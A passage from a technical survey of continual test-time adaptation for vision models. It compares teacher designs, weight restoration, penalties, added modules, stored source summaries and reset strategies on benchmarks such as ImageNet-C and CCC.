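| | frozen | 68.3 | 35.4 | 39.5 | 56.0 | 26.3 |
| RoTTA | moving | 82.3 | 13.2 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 1.1 |
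| | frozen | 79.7 | 32.9 | 39.7 | 56.6 | 21.7 |
| PETAL | moving | 56.3 | 36.8 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| | frozen | 78.8 | 32.3 | 39.8 | 55.4 | 16.3 |

Sójka and colleagues repeated these tests with batches of 10. Across both batch sizes, the methods with a moving teacher finished at least one point below the source model in 21 of 40 tests, while those with a frozen teacher did so in three.

However, avoiding collapse does not guarantee good accuracy. At batch size 64, freezing the teacher raised accuracy in 13 of the 20 comparisons and lowered it in the other seven. Among the methods with a teacher, only AdaContrast with a frozen teacher had a higher average accuracy over the five streams (50.4%) than recomputing the statistics alone (46.4%). RDumb, which has no teacher and resets at fixed intervals, averaged 53.3%.

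### Where the moving teacher does better

CoTTA on ImageNet-C provides the clearest evidence against freezing the teacher. After a single round, it reached 36.8% with a moving teacher and 31.7% with a frozen one. Over 20 rounds, those figures rose to 52.8% and 35.4%. The moving teacher helped more over the longer stream because it could absorb what the student had learned and give it better targets. Sójka and colleagues say that the frozen teacher over-regularises the student here, holding it too close to the source model's predictions.

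This result is hard to reconcile with the loss-only experiment, in which a moving teacher fell to 7.9% on the same stream. CoTTA's random resets don't explain the gap, since the complete method scored 53.5% without them. The two experiments used different learning rates, 0.01 for complete CoTTA and 0.00025 for the loss alone. Complete CoTTA also alters the teacher's images only when the source copy's confidence is low. Sójka and colleagues don't isolate the effect of either difference.

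CoTTA also loses its advantage with small batches and on CCC. With batches of 10, the moving teacher scored 3.8% over 20 rounds of ImageNet-C, compared with 27.6% for the frozen one. A car that adapts to one frame at a time is closer to this case than to batches of 64. On CCC, the moving teacher did worse than the frozen one even with batches of 64. The moving teacher's gain on ImageNet-C may come partly from repeating the same images 20 times, whereas CCC never repeats. But CCC is also five times as long, so the comparison can't separate the effects of repetition and length.

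Slower teachers use factors between the usual one and the one that freezes the teacher completely. The next table shows their accuracy in percent over 20 rounds at batch size 64.

| Stream | Method | β = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | AdaContrast | 79.0 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 85.4 |
| | CoTTA | 10.5 | 14.9 | 55.9 | 68.6 | 78.3 | 68.4 |
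| ImageNet-C | AdaContrast | 1.2 | 5.4 | 18.8 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 40.4 |
| | CoTTA | 0.3 | 23.6 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 35.4 |

In three of the four rows, a very slow teacher does better than a frozen one. For CoTTA, the largest margin is 9.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 19.7 on ImageNet-C. In the 100-round test described earlier, the slow teacher, with a factor of 0.9999, fell well below the frozen one. Sójka and colleagues say in the main text that this test used ImageNet-C but label it CIFAR-10-C in the appendix, so it's unclear which dataset the result is for.

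The moving-average formula is consistent with a failure that appears late. With a factor of 0.9999 on ImageNet-C, the source weights' direct share of the average is about 10% after 20 rounds but less than 0.001% after 100. The share falls faster on CIFAR-10-C, which has twice as many images per round.

The best factor also depends on the images. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests a range of factors on one ImageNet-C corruption at a time. A high factor worked best on average, but the best value varied with the type and severity of the corruption. The paper therefore argues for changing the factor during the stream. Doing so in a car would require a way to decide, without labels, when the teacher should update faster or slower.

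A simpler compromise is to update the teacher for a while and then freeze it. When Sójka and colleagues froze CoTTA's teacher after the first round, it scored 45.0% over 20 rounds of ImageNet-C, between the results for a teacher that kept updating and one frozen from the start. On DomainNet-126, it scored 49.1%, below the 56.0% of a teacher frozen from the start. Freezing late makes permanent any errors the teacher has already learned, and a deployed system has no marked first round after which to freeze it.

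All the CoTTA scores from Sójka and colleagues come from a cheaper version of the method. They reduced the number of altered views from 32 to one, which saved 31 forward passes per batch whenever the source copy's confidence was low. To check the effect, they compared both versions on the long streams:

- On ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the curves were almost the same.
- On DomainNet-126, one view was two to four points more accurate.
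- On CIFAR-10-C, 32 views were more accurate, but both versions eventually collapsed.

The reduction therefore doesn't explain CoTTA's high score on ImageNet-C, though it probably makes the method look worse on CIFAR-10-C. The comparison provides little evidence about street scenes, where CoTTA creates its views by resizing and mirroring frames instead of randomly altering photographs.

### How a student can surpass a frozen teacher

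On ImageNet-C, a student trained only on a frozen teacher's predictions can do better than the teacher. After 20 rounds with a frozen teacher at batch size 64, CoTTA's student scored 35.4%, compared with 31.4% for the same network with updated statistics but no training. The corresponding figures were 40.4% and 30.4% for AdaContrast, and 32.9% and 24.2% for RoTTA.

The student can learn from the teacher because they process different views of the same image. If they processed identical images with identical statistics, their predictions would start out identical, and the consistency loss would have no gradient. In CoTTA, the teacher may instead process an altered image while the student processes the original. Over many updates, the prediction that minimizes the student's loss on the original is the average of the teacher's predictions over the random alterations. If the teacher makes different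 mistakes on different versions, this average can be more accurate than the teacher's prediction for the original alone.

Sharing weights across images has a similar effect. Suppose ten foggy coats look almost the same to the student, and the teacher labels six of them "person" and four "building". A student that can't tell the coats apart will learn a probability of about 0.6 for "person" and label all ten "person", which is correct. But if the teacher labels only four of them "person", the student will get all ten wrong. Training therefore averages out scattered errors but spreads consistent ones. In fog, the errors may well be consistent, because low contrast affects every dark coat in much the same way.

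The contrastive loss gives the student a way to improve other than copying the teacher's class labels. It changes how the network groups images, which may explain why AdaContrast gained the most.

CoTTA's student is more accurate with a frozen teacher than without any teacher. When the student used its own outputs as pseudo-labels, its accuracy averaged 40.6% over four long streams, compared with 53.1% with a frozen teacher. Both figures are upper limits because they use the best of the tested learning rates for each stream, and choosing that rate requires labels.

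### Fixed errors and compounding errors

Sójka and colleagues argue that a frozen teacher's errors remain stationary and don't compound. They are right that the errors don't compound, at least through the teacher's weights. The student's earlier mistakes can't change those weights, so they can't make the pseudo-label for the same image any worse.

The teacher's errors are not strictly stationary, however. The teacher will probably make more mistakes at night than in light fog, so the number of errors changes with the stream. With batch normalisation, its predictions also depend on the other images in the batch. Restoring the teacher's source statistics would remove this dependence, but doing so lowered the average accuracy of CoTTA's student by 11.1 points over four long streams.

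A frozen teacher's errors can also accumulate in the student. Suppose the student correctly labels a coat pixel "person", with probabilities of 0.55 for "person" and 0.45 for "building", while the teacher gives 0.40 and 0.60. Each update raises the student's probability for "building", and its label becomes wrong once that probability passes 0.50. The updates shrink to zero as the probability approaches 0.60, whereas entropy minimisation would keep raising it towards 1 once "building" became the more likely class.

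CoTTA's results on CIFAR-10-C match this pattern. With a frozen teacher, its accuracy was 68.6% after one round and 68.3% over 20. Recomputing the statistics without training gave about 79% in both tests, so training on the frozen teacher's targets lowered accuracy by more than ten points almost at once, with little further decline. The negative flip rate, averaged over the four methods, supports this reading because it stayed level on every stream with frozen teachers but rose in most cases with moving ones.

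The limit applies only to images that the student trains on. During an hour of fog, the teacher supplies no targets for clear frames, so nothing in the loss directly holds the student to its earlier predictions for clear weather. The frozen teacher can still label a sunny street, but the system outputs the student's predictions. None of these classification tests scored the student on clean images.

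A frozen teacher also can't make up for updates that are too large. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by ten, RoTTA with a frozen teacher fell from 32.9% to 4.1% over 20 rounds of ImageNet-C. Because the teacher's weights had not changed, the failure most likely came from the student's own updates. In segmentation on CarlaTTA, freezing CoTTA's teacher reduced the damage from high learning rates but did not eliminate it.

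## Protecting the source weights with penalties, restoration and added modules

The student can lose accuracy in clear weather even when the teacher is frozen, so several methods limit the adapting model directly. Penalties discourage changes to weights that matter in clear weather, while restoration repeatedly moves weights back towards their source values. Other methods train only a small selection of weights, or freeze the network and train a small module attached to it. A developer can also ship a summary of the source data for the model to train on alongside the stream. Each limit reduces adaptation somewhat, because an update that makes clear-weather predictions worse may also help in fog.

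### EATA's penalty on important weights

EATA combines its sample selection with a penalty on distance from the source weights:

loss = S(x) H(x) + λ Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ⁰ is the source value of parameter i, ωᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The sum covers only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, since EATA trains nothing else.

The importance ωᵢ is an estimate of Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a parameter affects the model's predictions. The source model first assigns pseudo-labels to Q images from the source domain. EATA then computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss L for each image, squares it and averages the squares:

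ωᵢ = (1/Q) Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

In an invented example with two clear images, parameter a has gradients of 3 and −1, so its importance is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Parameter b has gradients of 0.2 and 0.4, so its importance is (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.1. If both parameters move by 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 for a and 0.001 for b.

Now suppose that, on foggy images, the entropy loss falls by 1 for each unit that either parameter moves. With λ = 1, the best distance Δ minimises −Δ + ωΔ², which gives Δ = 1/(2ω). Parameter a therefore moves by 0.1 and b by 5. The penalty prevents most of the adaptation in a but little of it in b.

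Near a well-trained source model, half of the Fisher-weighted sum approximates the rise in the clear-weather loss. The approximation gets worse as the weights move away from their source values. It also treats each parameter separately, so it misses harm that arises only when two parameters change together.

The estimate needs images from the source domain but no labels. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* used 2,000 of them, which took 2,000 forward and backward passes before adaptation began. Results were stable with 300 or more images. The paper suggests using a detector for unusual inputs to pick these images out of the unlabelled test data. A car developer could instead record clear-weather frames before release. EATA computes the importance values once and uses them for every kind of weather.

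Images that the source model labels confidently contribute little to the importance estimate. The loss gradient with respect to the top class's score is −0.02 at 98% confidence and −0.4 at 60%. Squaring these gradients gives the uncertain image 400 times as much weight, other things being equal. A parameter that supports many confident, correct labels can therefore be rated as unimportant.

EATA is ETA with the penalty added, so comparing the two shows the penalty's effect. On ImageNet-C, with a reset before each corruption, the error averaged 51.9% for ETA and 52.2% for EATA. The penalty also raised the error by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and on ImageNet-R. But after adaptation to severe Gaussian noise, EATA was much more accurate than ETA on clean images. EATA's clean accuracy also stayed close to its original level through all 15 corruptions without resets. However, each method adapted again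 during the clean test, so these scores reflect both what the model kept and what it relearned.

The penalty doesn't cover the normalisation statistics, so it can't prevent the errors that come from keeping fog statistics in clear weather.

### Returning weights to their source values

After each update, CoTTA resets a random selection of the student's weights:

W ← M ⊙ W₀ + (1 − M) ⊙ W

W₀ denotes the source weights, and ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication. Each entry of the mask M is redrawn at every step and is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Wang, Fink and colleagues set p to 0.01.

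If CoTTA restores each weight with probability p at every step, the expected share of weights it has never restored after n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, this share is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 steps. In a car that updates on all 30 frames per second, CoTTA would restore half the weights at least once within 2.3 seconds and 99% within about 15 seconds. The restored weights start to change again at the next update.

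Suppose every update moves a weight a distance u further from its source value. Without restoration, an hour at 30 updates per second would move it by 108,000u. With restoration at p = 0.01, its expected distance levels off at (1 − p)u/p, or 99u. This limit also applies to useful changes. If the weight had to move by 500u to suit the fog, it would get only about a fifth of the way on average.

ROID, a method that trains normalisation layers, moves every weight slightly towards the source instead of resetting a few completely. As Sójka and colleagues describe it, ROID continually combines the source weights with the updated ones:

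θ ← mθ + (1 − m)θ₀

With m = 0.99, averaging makes every weight under a steady push u settle at a distance of 99u from the source. Random restoration gives the same average distance, but individual weights differ. At any moment, about 37% of them are at least 100u from the source and 5% are at least 300u away, while others have just returned to it. Weights within one filter can therefore be at very different stages of adaptation.

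EATA's penalty, like ROID's averaging, pulls weights back toward their source values. One gradient step on the penalty reduces a weight's distance from its source value by the fraction 2αλω, where α is the learning rate. With EATA's ImageNet settings (α = 0.00025 and λ = 2,000), that fraction equals ω, leaving aside the optimiser's momentum. A weight with importance ω = 0.01 moves back by 1% of its distance at each step, as in ROID with m = 0.99. Less important weights move back more slowly. ROID needs no importance estimate, but it restrains every trained weight equally.

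PETAL, which Brahma and Rai introduced in 2023, uses Fisher information to choose which weights to restore. It computes squared gradients on the current batch and restores the weights with the smallest values. Suppose two weights have each changed by 0.2 during adaptation to fog, and their squared gradients on the latest foggy frame are 0.09 and 0.0001. PETAL keeps the first weight's change, which affects the current predictions, and is more likely to undo the second. EATA instead calculates importance from clear images. PETAL preserves more of the current adaptation, but it may never restore a weight that strongly affects predictions in both fog and clear weather.

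In CoTTA's ablation on CIFAR-10-C, random restoration helped mainly on the later corruptions. It reduced the error by 1.2 points on average, but on each of the first three corruptions it changed the error by at most 0.6 points, and two of those changes were increases. From the sixth corruption on, it reduced the error every time, by between 1.3 and 3.0 points. We would expect this pattern if restoration mainly limits damage that builds up.

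The brightness results are especially informative because brightness is the mildest of these corruptions, so its images are the closest to clean ones. The source model had 9.3% error on brightness, and recomputing the statistics without training reduced this to 8.4%. CoTTA without restoration had 9.4% error after adapting to ten other corruptions, so its training had cancelled that gain. With restoration, the error was 7.5%.

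Restoration doesn't help on every stream. In tests by Sójka and colleagues, CoTTA was slightly more accurate without it over 20 rounds of ImageNet-C. PETAL didn't consistently beat CoTTA on their long streams either. PETAL also adds a penalty based on a distribution over weights estimated during source training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its restoration rule.

Comparisons with ROID have the same problem. *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 54.5% for ROID and 62.7% for CoTTA after one round of ImageNet-C. But ROID also uses a different loss, and it weights samples by their certainty and diversity, so averaging with the source weights may explain only part of the difference.

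### Training a small selection of weights

*Distribution-Aware Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces DAT, a method for street scenes that selects which of the network's own weights may change. It uses a student, a moving-average teacher and the pixel-by-pixel loss from CoTTA.

For each frame, the teacher makes several predictions, either with parts of its prediction head randomly switched off or from altered copies of the frame. DAT measures how much these predictions vary at each pixel. It treats high variation as a sign of a large distribution shift and low variation as a sign of a small one. In fog, the predictions might vary a lot for pixels on the dark coat and only a little for those on the nearby road.

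DAT then computes the loss gradient separately for the uncertain and stable pixels, and trains the weights with the largest gradients in either group. It calls the weights selected on the uncertain pixels "domain-specific", and these are meant to adapt to the new conditions. The "task-relevant" weights, selected on the stable pixels, are meant to preserve the segmentation task. A large gradient shows only that a weight affects the loss on those pixels, not that it plays the intended role.

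DAT adds about 0.1% of the network's weights to its trainable selection with each frame. After 100 frames, it stops adding weights and keeps training the selected ones, which make up at most 10% of the network. When the domain changes, it clears the selection and starts again, so a deployed system would need a way to detect that change.

Clearing the selection doesn't by itself return the weights to their source values. If DAT trains 10% of the weights in fog and a different 10% at night, up to 20% may differ from the source afterwards. Limiting how many weights are trained at one time therefore doesn't limit total drift.

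In an ablation on ACDC's four conditions, mIoU was 56.7 without adaptation. Training only the domain-specific parameters raised it to 60.2, training only the task-relevant parameters to 60.3, and training both to 61.1. Either group alone provided most of the gain, so the ablation offers little evidence that the two groups serve separate functions.

Ni and colleagues found that the score began to fall when they trained more than 10% of the weights, and they attribute this to forgetting. But the test included no clear images, and error accumulation could explain the fall just as well.

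### Adding modules to a frozen network

EcoTTA freezes all the original weights and trains small added networks instead. Song and colleagues divide the image-processing part of the model into four or five sections and attach one small network, made up of a normalisation layer and a convolution block, to each. Before release, the developer trains these networks on labelled source data, for ten epochs on CIFAR and three on ImageNet.

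In use, EcoTTA lowers the entropy of sufficiently confident predictions and adds a penalty:

loss = entropy + λ Σ ‖x̃ₖ − xₖ‖₁

Here x̃ₖ is the adapted output of section k, and xₖ is the output of the corresponding frozen section. The double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. Unlike EATA's squared penalty, this one pulls equally hard on small and large differences.

EATA's and EcoTTA's penalties both use the source model, but they protect its behavior on different images. EATA's importance values come from clear images and still reflect them after an hour of fog. EcoTTA compares the adapted and original outputs only on the current frames, so in fog it keeps the model close to the original network's outputs on foggy images, without checking any clear ones.

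Freezing the original network also saves memory. Training a layer requires storing its inputs from the forward pass, which take up far more memory than the weights. EcoTTA doesn't need to store the inputs to frozen layers, so it used 918 MB in a segmentation test in which Tent used 2,721 MB.

ViDA adds adapters, pairs of small matrices that modify a layer's output. The first matrix maps the layer's features to r numbers, and the second maps them back. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, an adapter with r = 4 has 6,144 weights, compared with 589,824 in a full matrix. An adapter's rank, at most r, is the number of independent directions in which it can change the output.

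A low-rank adapter can make only a few kinds of change, while a high-rank adapter has more freedom to fit a particular domain. According to Ni and colleagues, ViDA combines both so that they can learn different representations of the domains. A low rank doesn't limit the size of the change, so even a rank-one adapter could strongly bias the model towards predicting "building" in every frame.

VPTTA leaves the network unchanged and alters its input. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Each Test Image Deserves A Specific Prompt*, developed it for medical images from different hospitals. It processes each image in four steps:

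1. A Fourier transform separates the image into broad and fine patterns.
2. VPTTA multiplies the strength of the broadest patterns by a small grid of trainable numbers, the prompt, and converts the result back into an image.
3. One gradient step adjusts the prompt to bring the feature means and standard deviations closer to reference statistics based on those stored in the source model.
4. The frozen network segments the adjusted image.

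For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the prompt has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 numbers. It covers patterns that repeat at most twice across the image, so it can correct overall brightness and colour but can't restore the local contrast between a coat and a wall. The method also depends on stored statistics, so it has little to match in a network with few batch normalisation layers.

VPTTA gives each image its own prompt but still learns from earlier images. It keeps the prompts for the last 40 images and starts each new prompt from a weighted average of the 16 whose images have broad patterns most similar to the new image's. For normalisation, it mixes the image's own statistics with the reference statistics. The reference statistics make up 91% of the mixture for the first image, 33% for the 40th and 10% for the 500th.

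Chen and colleagues tested these parts on segmenting the optic disc and cup in eye images. They report the Dice score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Version of VPTTA | Dice score |
|---|---|
| Source model | 65.86 |
| Prompt only | 66.90 |
| Prompt and stored prompts | 70.24 |
| Prompt and mixed statistics | 69.58 |
| All three | 71.93 |

Training a new prompt from scratch added only about one point. Most of the gain depended on information from earlier images or on the changed normalisation.

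### What freezing the network protects

If the original weights are frozen, the operator can always recover the source model by switching off the added module, but the system may still mislabel clear images while the module is on.

Suppose the frozen part of a network gives a pixel from a person's coat in a clear-weather image a score of 4 for "person" and 1 for "building". With just these two classes, the probability of "person" is 95%. A module trained in fog then adds 4 to the score for "building" because it has learned to correct for low contrast. The scores become 4 and 5, so the probability of "person" drops to 27% and the pixel is mislabeled, even though none of the original weights have changed.

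Song and colleagues found that modules can collapse in practice too. When they removed EcoTTA's output penalty and ran 100 rounds of CIFAR-100-C, the error eventually climbed, even though the original network stayed frozen. With the penalty, the error remained stable, so the stability came from restricting the outputs as well as freezing the weights.

Song and colleagues' comparison with other designs for small devices supports the same conclusion. TinyTL freezes most of a network and trains its biases and small added modules. They replaced TinyTL's supervised loss with entropy minimisation. On CIFAR-100-C, TinyTL's error was 40.5% with a reset before each corruption and 77.4% without resets, worse than the source model's 73.8%. Because TinyTL changes the original biases, this is a less strict test than the EcoTTA ablation.

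A module can be stable because it changes very little. AuxAdapt adds a small network that adjusts only the final predictions, and its error rose much less, from 44.0% with resets to 45.8% without them. But on the continuous stream it did worse than the simpler method of recomputing the normalisation statistics without any training, which had an error of 44.5%.

VPTTA's score also fell slightly when Chen and colleagues repeated the sequence of hospitals, from 71.93 in the first round to 71.55 in the second and 71.07 in the third. Its weights were frozen, so the drop must come from something else that carries over between images, such as the stored prompts or the changing mixture of statistics. Tent's score fell much more, from 68.13 to 59.02. Each model was tested only on images from hospitals outside its training set, so neither result measures source performance.

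A tester therefore has to score clear images with the module on and in the state it reached in fog. That state includes any memory of earlier images, which the tester has to copy along with the module. A second run with the module off shows how much performance the operator could recover by disabling it. If a method freezes all the source weights and restores the stored statistics, the second score should match the source model's exactly, so it doesn't measure how the adapted system performs.

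### Keeping a summary of the source data

The protections described so far use little or no source data while the system is running. In their comparison with continual learning, Maharana and colleagues describe stored examples as forbidden or severely restricted in test-time adaptation. Some methods relax this restriction by storing a summary of the training images.

The smallest summaries contain feature statistics, such as the mean and variance of each channel. A network with batch normalisation already stores these, so using them requires no additional source data. But they describe all classes together and may change little if the model stops recognising a rare class such as "person". Class prototypes are more specific because each is the average feature vector for one class. RMT, a student-teacher method, stores source prototypes and trains the model to keep its features close to them.

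DO-ALL, by Jang and colleagues, stores synthetic images. Before release, dataset distillation compresses the labelled training set into a few of these images per class, chosen so that training on them has a similar effect to training on the full set. DO-ALL also saves the source model's class scores and features for each image. Together, the images, scores and features are the method's "anchors".

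The table shows how far some of these methods depart from using the source model alone.

| Method | Source material needed before adaptation | What the running system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| CoTTA, ROID | none beyond the model | a copy of the source weights |
| VPTTA | none beyond the model | the model's stored statistics |
| EATA | unlabelled source-domain images | importance values and source values of the scales and shifts |
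| EcoTTA | labelled training images | small networks trained on them |
| RMT | training images | class prototypes |
| DO-ALL | labelled training set | synthetic images, class scores and features |

A method may need only a small share of the source data. EcoTTA's error on CIFAR-100-C was 36.3% when its small networks trained on all the source images and 37.2% when they trained on 5% of them. DO-ALL needs the full training set to distill it into synthetic images, but the deployed system never receives the originals. This reduces the exposure of the original images, although the synthetic ones could still reveal private information.

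During adaptation, DO-ALL pairs each incoming image with the anchor whose features are most similar. It then adds three losses to those of the method it is protecting:

- Replay trains the model to reproduce the source model's prediction for the synthetic image.
- Mixing blends the incoming image with the anchor and trains the model to predict the same blend of their class probabilities.
- Feature alignment brings the distributions of features from the incoming and synthetic images closer together.

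Replay supplies training images that stand in for the source domain, which a foggy stream lacks. When an update for fog would raise the loss on these images, the replay gradient can oppose it. Stored images also have an advantage over stored features because the current network can reprocess them, whereas features become outdated as the network's earlier layers change. DO-ALL still uses the old features to find the nearest anchor, though, so large drift could make the pairing less reliable.

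DO-ALL also returns some groups of weights towards the source after an update. It estimates how much the update Δθ harmed performance on the anchors:

harm = Σ ( g · Δθ + ½ h(Δθ)² )

Here g is the gradient of the anchor losses and h is a running average of squared gradients. The first term is positive when the update moves in a direction that raises those losses. If a group's harm exceeds a threshold, DO-ALL moves its weights between 0.4% and 4.6% of the way back to their source values, and moves them further when the harm is greater. CoTTA instead restores weights at random, regardless of whether the changes to them were useful or harmful.

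To separate the effects of the anchors and the restoration, Jang and colleagues added first one and then the other to ROID on one round of ImageNet-C. ROID alone had 54.5% error. The three anchor losses reduced it to 54.0%, and selective restoration then reduced it to 53.6%. Restoration lowered the error by almost as much as the three losses did, even though ROID already averages its weights with the source weights.

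The complete system helped methods with weaker protection more, reducing EATA's error from 58.0% to 56.6% and RMT's from 59.8% to 57.4%. RMT's error depended on the choice of anchor, rising to 60.2% with random anchors and 61.9% with the least similar ones. The set of synthetic images can be small, since one per class gave 53.7% error with ROID, almost the same as ten per class. Ten per class took up 1.55 GB for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

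On the long CCC stream, DO-ALL raised ROID's average accuracy from 33.6% to 34.7%. Most of the gain came from the hardest version, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 15.5%. The standard deviations there were 2.5 and 1.5 points over nine runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

All these experiments classify whole images. A street scene contains many classes at once, so the single nearest anchor may match the road and buildings but contain no person like the one at the kerb. The scores also come from corrupted images, and accuracy on the anchors can't replace a test on clean ones. The model trains on the anchors throughout the stream, so it could keep labelling them correctly while getting worse on real clear-weather photographs.

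## Deciding when to reset and when to switch between stored adaptations

CoTTA undoes a little of the adaptation at every step by randomly restoring some weights, whereas a full reset discards all of it. The designer has to decide when a reset is worth that loss, and whether to save the adapted weights in case the same conditions return.

### Resetting on a timer

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) changes ETA only by reloading the source values of the scales and shifts every 1,000 steps. The method has no penalty term and needs no source images.

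The reset interval was chosen by running ETA with periodic resets on ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, repeated until it had processed 750,000 images. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.0% with 500, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000. Long intervals did little harm because ETA's accuracy rose quickly, peaked after about 12,500 images (200 steps at batch size 64), and then fell slowly. A developer can't simply copy the 1,000-step interval, because a car that updates on every frame at 30 frames per second would complete 1,000 steps in 33 seconds, on frames that nearly all show the same street.

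The same paper introduced the CCC stream, which has three levels of difficulty. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in percent. The ImageNet-C column is an average over ten runs of 750,000 images, each with the 15 corruptions in a different order.

| Method | ImageNet-C | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
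| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

RDumb is ETA with resets added, and on medium CCC the resets raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. Of the seven earlier methods that train weights, only EATA stayed above the source model in every column, and RDumb beat EATA in all of them. Press and colleagues concluded that more elaborate safeguards neither reliably prevented collapse nor outperformed a simple reset. They also argued that a penalty like EATA's slows useful adaptation, since EATA did worse than ETA on the shorter ImageNet-C stream.

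The conclusion is less certain for other networks. On hard CCC, EATA was more accurate than RDumb with four of the nine architectures tested. With one of them, a Swin transformer, RDumb was 8.0% accurate, below the source model's 9.3%.

In the September 2026 comparison by Sójka and colleagues, RDumb had the highest average accuracy at batch size 64 (53.3%, against 50.5% for EATA and 36.4% for the source model). It was the most accurate method on only one of the five long streams, CCC, but it led on average because it did badly on none of them. EATA, for example, scored 61.6% on CIFAR-10-C, against 81.1% for RDumb. With batches of 10, RDumb averaged 46.2%, behind EATA at 47.6% and AdaContrast with a frozen teacher at 48.8%.

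The comparison included PeTTA, which Hoang and colleagues designed for recurring conditions. PeTTA monitors how far the model is diverging and adjusts the adaptation accordingly, instead of resetting. It averaged 46.6% at batch size 64 and 46.3% at batch size 10, so its greater complexity brought no clear advantage over resetting on a timer.

### What a fixed interval wastes

A reset helps a model that has deteriorated but harms one that is still working well. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured both effects for RDumb on hard CCC by comparing accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset. About 40% of resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, and the rest raised it by an average of 4.3 points. On average, then, a reset immediately lowered accuracy by about two points, so RDumb's overall benefit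 must come from preventing later damage.

After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier peak, about a fifth of the interval between resets. If the other resets needed no recovery time, recovery took up about 9% of all steps.

A timer can also act too late. If a car's model resets every 20 minutes and starts to fail two minutes after a reset, it will give bad labels for the next 18 minutes. Shorter intervals limit this damage but discard more good adaptation. A fixed interval is especially hard to choose when conditions last for unpredictable periods. Lim and colleagues created a version of hard CCC in which each corruption lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches at random. On this version, adding RDumb's timer to ROID, which already averages its weights with the source weights, lowered accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, whereas on the regular version it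 raised accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%.

### Adaptive and selective resets

Lim and colleagues' own method, ASR, monitors how strongly the predictions concentrate on a few classes. For each batch it averages the class scores of all images, converts the result into probabilities p̂ and computes

Cₜ = Σ p̂(c) log p̂(c)

This is entropy with the sign reversed. It reaches its maximum of 0 when one class has all the probability, so a high value suggests collapse.

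ASR averages the scores before converting them to probabilities, which gives confident predictions more influence. Suppose one image has scores of 8 and 0 for two classes, and another has 0 and 2. The average scores are 4 and 1, which give the first class a probability of 95% and a C of −0.19. Averaging the two images' probabilities instead gives 56% and a C of −0.69, which doesn't reflect the first image's very confident prediction. Averaging probabilities failed on hard CCC, with an accuracy of 0.69%.

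ASR resets the model when Cₜ is higher than a moving average of its earlier values. The average starts well above the expected level to prevent an early reset, and returns to that starting value after each reset. Resets therefore depend partly on how long it has been since the last one. For example, if C stays near −4, the average starts at −2, and each new value has a weight of 0.5%, then after 1,000 steps the average is only 0.013 above −4. A small fluctuation will then trigger a reset even if the model is healthy. Lim and colleagues found that allowing more of these false alarms improved accuracy. In their view, a batch with heavily skewed predictions is bad training material whether or not the model is collapsing.

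A reset need not cover the whole network. ASR resets this share of the layers, counting back from the output:

r = r₀ + λᵣ (Cₜ − C̄ₜ₋₁)

Here C̄ is the moving average, r₀ is the minimum share of layers to reset, and λᵣ is a scaling factor. In a network with 15 layers, a share of 0.5 resets the last eight. The method resets the last layers because earlier work found that wrong labels corrupt the layers near the output first.

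ASR is also designed to recover useful knowledge lost in the reset. Between resets, it keeps a plain average of the trained weights and of their squared gradients, which estimate each weight's importance. At each reset, it merges these into long-term averages, with the latest period counting for 10%. A penalty like EATA's then pulls important weights towards their long-term average, which reflects earlier adaptation, instead of towards the source weights. Using a plain average within each period keeps the last, most corrupted weights from dominating. Resetting late also gives corrupted weights more influence. When Lim and colleagues delayed each reset until C exceeded its moving average by 0.01, ETA's accuracy with ASR on a recurring stream fell from 36.9% to 28.3%.

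The penalty is strongest when the adapting model and the source model disagree on many labels. If they disagree on half the images, the penalty has a quarter of its maximum strength. However, disagreement doesn't always mean that adaptation has gone wrong, because successful adaptation also changes the predicted labels.

The next table shows how accuracy changed when Lim and colleagues removed parts of ASR from its combination with ROID. Accuracy is in percent, measured on one CCC stream per level.

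| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID alone | 49.7 | 40.2 | 11.8 | 33.9 |
| ROID with complete ASR | 51.2 | 42.4 | 21.4 | 38.3 |
| Reset every 20,000 steps instead of on the signal | 49.8 | 40.6 | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| Reset of all layers instead of some | 49.8 | 40.4 | 16.0 | 35.4 |
| No recovery penalty | 51.0 | 42.2 | 20.2 | 37.8 |

In the same setting, ROID with RDumb's timer also averaged 35.4%, so adaptive timing did no better than a timer when each reset covered all layers. It helped only when combined with partial resets, and the recovery penalty added just half a point.

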